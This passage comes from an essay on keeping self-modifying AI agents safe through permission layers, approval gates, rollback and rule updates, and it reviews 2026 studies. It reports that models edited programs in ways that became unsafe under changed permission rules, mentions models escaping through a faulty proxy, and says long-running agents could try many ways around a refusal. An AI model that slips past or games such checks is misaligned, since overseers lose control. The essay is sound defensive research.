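The test used drafts written in advance instead of live proposals from a model, and a simple scoring program in place of the safety component. It shows that the loop can run, but Malomgré and Simoens don't claim that it shows clinical safety.

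In a second test, a learned scoring function gave credit to 5,710 of the 8,000 points on a grid, and 4,927 of those were wrong. Twelve rounds of patches removed every wrong credit without removing any of the 783 correct ones. By then the safety component had accumulated 739 corrections, so quick patching can make a core much larger. It can also break things. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of releases of hand-maintained harnesses, in which tuning often stalled or damaged performance on earlier tasks.

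Staged release and rollback are still proposals, since neither test used them. In the sample batch that Malomgré and Simoens print, the rollout field is empty and the signature field contains only "regression-verified".

### What a rollback leaves behind

*Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) simulated rollback in a system that rearranges a team of AI investment agents as markets change. In 450 of 576 simulated incidents, such as a corrupted agent or stale data, the system recovered within three updates. In one run, market conditions changed suddenly just after a new team started its trial. The rollback worked, but only after the trial portfolio had fallen 1.2%.

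Restoring an old rule also doesn't erase what an agent learned while the new one applied. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a language model a cautious description of itself, replaced it with a decisive one, let the model accumulate memories, and then restored the cautious description. Another model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average rating was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

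That experiment used only five tasks. In a follow-up with two other models, the answers also stayed far from the originals after the description was restored. But Tallam didn't test restoring the description and clearing the memory together, so the follow-up can't show that memory was the cause. Still, a firm that withdraws a bad rule should check what its agents stored while the rule was in force.

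### The argument from speed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

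At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year. A permission layer left unchanged for that year would have to restrict agents that can complete tasks about ten times as long as before. Even with reviews every three months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 between reviews. An agent that can work on one problem for days has time to try hundreds of ways around a refusal.

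Tallam similarly concludes from the way agents change themselves that people should review an agent as often as its deepest changing part changes. If an agent updates its memory every day, a monthly review of its instructions is too infrequent.

The reply is that a limit on access doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. The email agent in Alhindi's team had no channel to the bank, and a better model wouldn't have given it one. Narrow permissions also stopped most of Alhindi's hostile-code attacks, and those that succeeded used only functions the agent was allowed to call.

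Within those functions, an agent's ability matters more, because a better agent can do more harm with the same permissions. A rule about content, such as whether a reply is safe to send, can become outdated as agents find new ways to phrase things. Better agents may also find flaws in the core sooner, as the OpenAI models did when they escaped through a faulty proxy.

Rapid AI progress is therefore a strong reason to keep the core's code easy to repair and to keep revising rules that judge content, but a weak reason to revisit the rule that the email agent can't reach the bank. It also helps defenders, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents typically updated a kernel's proof in about half an hour.

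### Approvals that go out of date

A change can be safe when it passes the gate and become unsafe later, even if nobody modifies it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that repeatedly edited small programs to make them run more efficiently.

Each program handles requests for protected actions. The original version makes a full permission check before every action, which takes 12 units of work. A second version stores the result and repeats the full check only when the version number of its access token changes. Looking up that number takes one unit. The second version passes every test. Then the permission service introduces delegation, which lets one permission depend on another higher up a chain. When someone withdraws the higher permission, the token's version number stays the same, so the second version continues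 to act without permission.

In 72 runs, the models edited programs for four generations before the permission rules changed. The original programs stayed correct in every run. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol edited, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's edited programs tended to fail at permitted work instead, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

The models could usually repair the unsafe programs, but the system didn't always use the repairs. In another 48 runs, Zhang and colleagues used selection methods from two existing systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, which choose a program from an archive by its score. They compared keeping the old scores with testing the archive again under the new rules:

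| Result after 60 edits, out of 48 runs | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe on the regular tests | 22 | 0 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the regular tests | 7 | 48 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

All 22 unsafe programs in the first row came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and each of those archives also contained a correct program. The independent tests combined events in ways that the regular tests didn't. Three programs were still unsafe there, so even the reliability of a fresh approval depends on the quality of its tests.

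Two simple precautions also proved unreliable. One is to return to the last version that passed. In the 72 runs, the latest program to have passed all the old tests was unsafe under the new rules in 20 cases and wrong in some other way in 15. The other is to keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails. In a separate experiment, an unsafe program and both of its proposed replacements failed in 14 cases. Keeping the program left it unsafe every time, while returning to the original restored safety every time. "Failing stale" carries a similar risk, because the last configuration that worked may have worked only under the old rules.

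Rechecking programs before running them required 23% more tests, but the programs still cost 36% less to run than the originals, not counting the tests. The gate should therefore record which version of the rules each approval relied on, and test again when those rules change. Exo's default guardian checks a new version only when the agent asks to activate it, so it would miss approvals that later rule changes had made outdated.

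Changing rules quickly can also add work, because if the firm revises its rules every week, it may have to retest every approved tool every week. The original programs avoided this problem by making the full permission check before every action. Reusing the result of an earlier check saves money only while the assumptions behind it are still true.

### What no automatic gate can do

Retesting still requires a gate that can tell good changes from bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can do this for every possible program. The proof concerns a gate that must always finish with a yes or no, accept every improvement and reject every other change.

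Suppose such a gate *V* exists, and the current program *p* has a score of 0. Someone proposes a program *q* that contains a copy of the gate. It runs the gate on its own code, then does the opposite of what the answer calls for:

- If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, meaning that the gate accepts *q*, then *q* does its job badly and scores 0.
- If *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0, meaning that the gate rejects *q*, then *q* does its job well and scores 1.

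If the gate accepts *q*, it has accepted a program that is no better than *p*. If it rejects *q*, it has rejected an improvement. It is wrong either way, so no gate can be perfect. A theorem in the theory of computation guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as *q* does.

Moser and colleagues show that adding randomness doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to write, but the gate would still fail on *q*.

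This limits a permission layer less than it might seem to. A gate can meet either requirement alone, most simply by rejecting everything or accepting everything. A firm that cares mainly about safety can use a gate that rejects doubtful changes and accept losing some improvements. The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that uses human review, or to narrower questions that a program can always settle, such as whether one Cedar policy allows more than another.

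Setting limits in advance recovers much of what the theorem rules out. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time. Moser and colleagues prove that the gate can then always find an improvement if at least one proposal measures as better within that time. The trick with *q* fails because *q* would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the time allowed for testing *q*.

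But the measured score can rise while the real one falls. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its measured score is 0 and its real score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another. The gate accepts each update because the measured score rises, even though nobody is trying to fool it. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the real score has fallen to 5.

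The regression tests in the Alignment Flywheel have the same limitation. A long series of patches could pass them all while protection gets worse in cases they don't cover. To address the time limit, Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for each change and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer test.

### Errors in the rules themselves

A core can also enforce a wrong rule perfectly. In Alzahrani's system, CMAS, language models propose changes to an investment team, while a fixed layer that they can't edit enforces limits on borrowing and other risks. Alzahrani warns that "nothing in CMAS detects a wrong constraint".

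The warning is about one system, but the firm's permission layer has the same weakness. If an employee enters the payment limit as 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, the layer will enforce 50,000, and any test that checks the layer against its rules will pass. Patching quickly doesn't solve this, because the verifier in the Alignment Flywheel compares drafts with the hospital's norms and can't detect that a norm is wrong. But once someone notices the error, a core that is easy to change can be corrected sooner.

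Alzahrani also showed that a gate can meet its error target while judging changes by the wrong standard. The gate replayed the same simulated events with the current team and the proposed one, and approved a change only if it brought a minimum improvement. In 2,112 decisions, it approved changes that fell short of that minimum 3.4% of the time, below its target of 5%. But when Alzahrani told the system to consider only investment returns, a growing gap appeared between new teams' performance in their trial period and their performance in use. This was a single test in a simulator.

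Evidence that a rule is wrong has to come from somewhere else. A supplier may complain, or an accountant who compares the bank statement with the goods received may find a payment that nobody should have approved. They need a way to report the problem to someone who can change the rules.

### A fixed interface with fast-changing rules

The two designs are more alike than their descriptions suggest. The Alignment Flywheel keeps its interface fixed, and the small trusted core separates policy from mechanism so that its rules can change. A natural compromise is to keep the interface fixed, change the code rarely and change the rules as needed.

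Tallam gives a rough formula that helps explain why this could work. The difficulty of governing a part of an agent is

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*).

Here *μ* is how often the part changes, *c* how strongly it affects behaviour, *r* how easily people can undo a change and *o* how easily they can see it. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and *ε* is a constant set to 0.05. With Tallam's illustrative values, an agent's written self-description changes constantly but scores only 0.02, while its weights change much less often but score 0.90. If the firm's rules are as easy to read and restore as the self-description, they score about 0.05 even when *μ* and *c* are both 1. The numbers are guesses, and restoring a rule doesn't bring back money that has already gone. Still, under the formula, frequent changes are less worrying when people can see and undo them.

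The compromise depends on what the interface checks. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the original programs in effect checked whether an action was currently permitted, and that check still worked after the rules changed. The lower-overhead programs checked whether a version number had changed, which was no longer enough. A core's interface should therefore check whether an action is currently permitted, and the rules should specify the reasons.

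Rules that tighten restrictions may be urgent and could take effect without approval, as in Progent, while rules that loosen them wait for a person. The warfarin batch did both. It blocked a phrase, but it also marked a kind of case as audited, which can let similar drafts through without review. In the hospital test, three drafts that the system had held were later allowed, although all three were already going to a clinician. Splitting such a batch would let the block take effect quickly while someone examined the rest. The block would still need a staged release, because fast rule changes have caused major outages.

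Finally, if the part that judges content can only refuse, it can change faster than the part that controls access. The firm could then update its invoice checker every day without the risk that a bad update gives an agent new access.

This arrangement would meet most of the demands of both sides, but it can't handle dangers that are impossible to describe through the interface, such as a fraud that can be detected only by knowing who ordered the goods.
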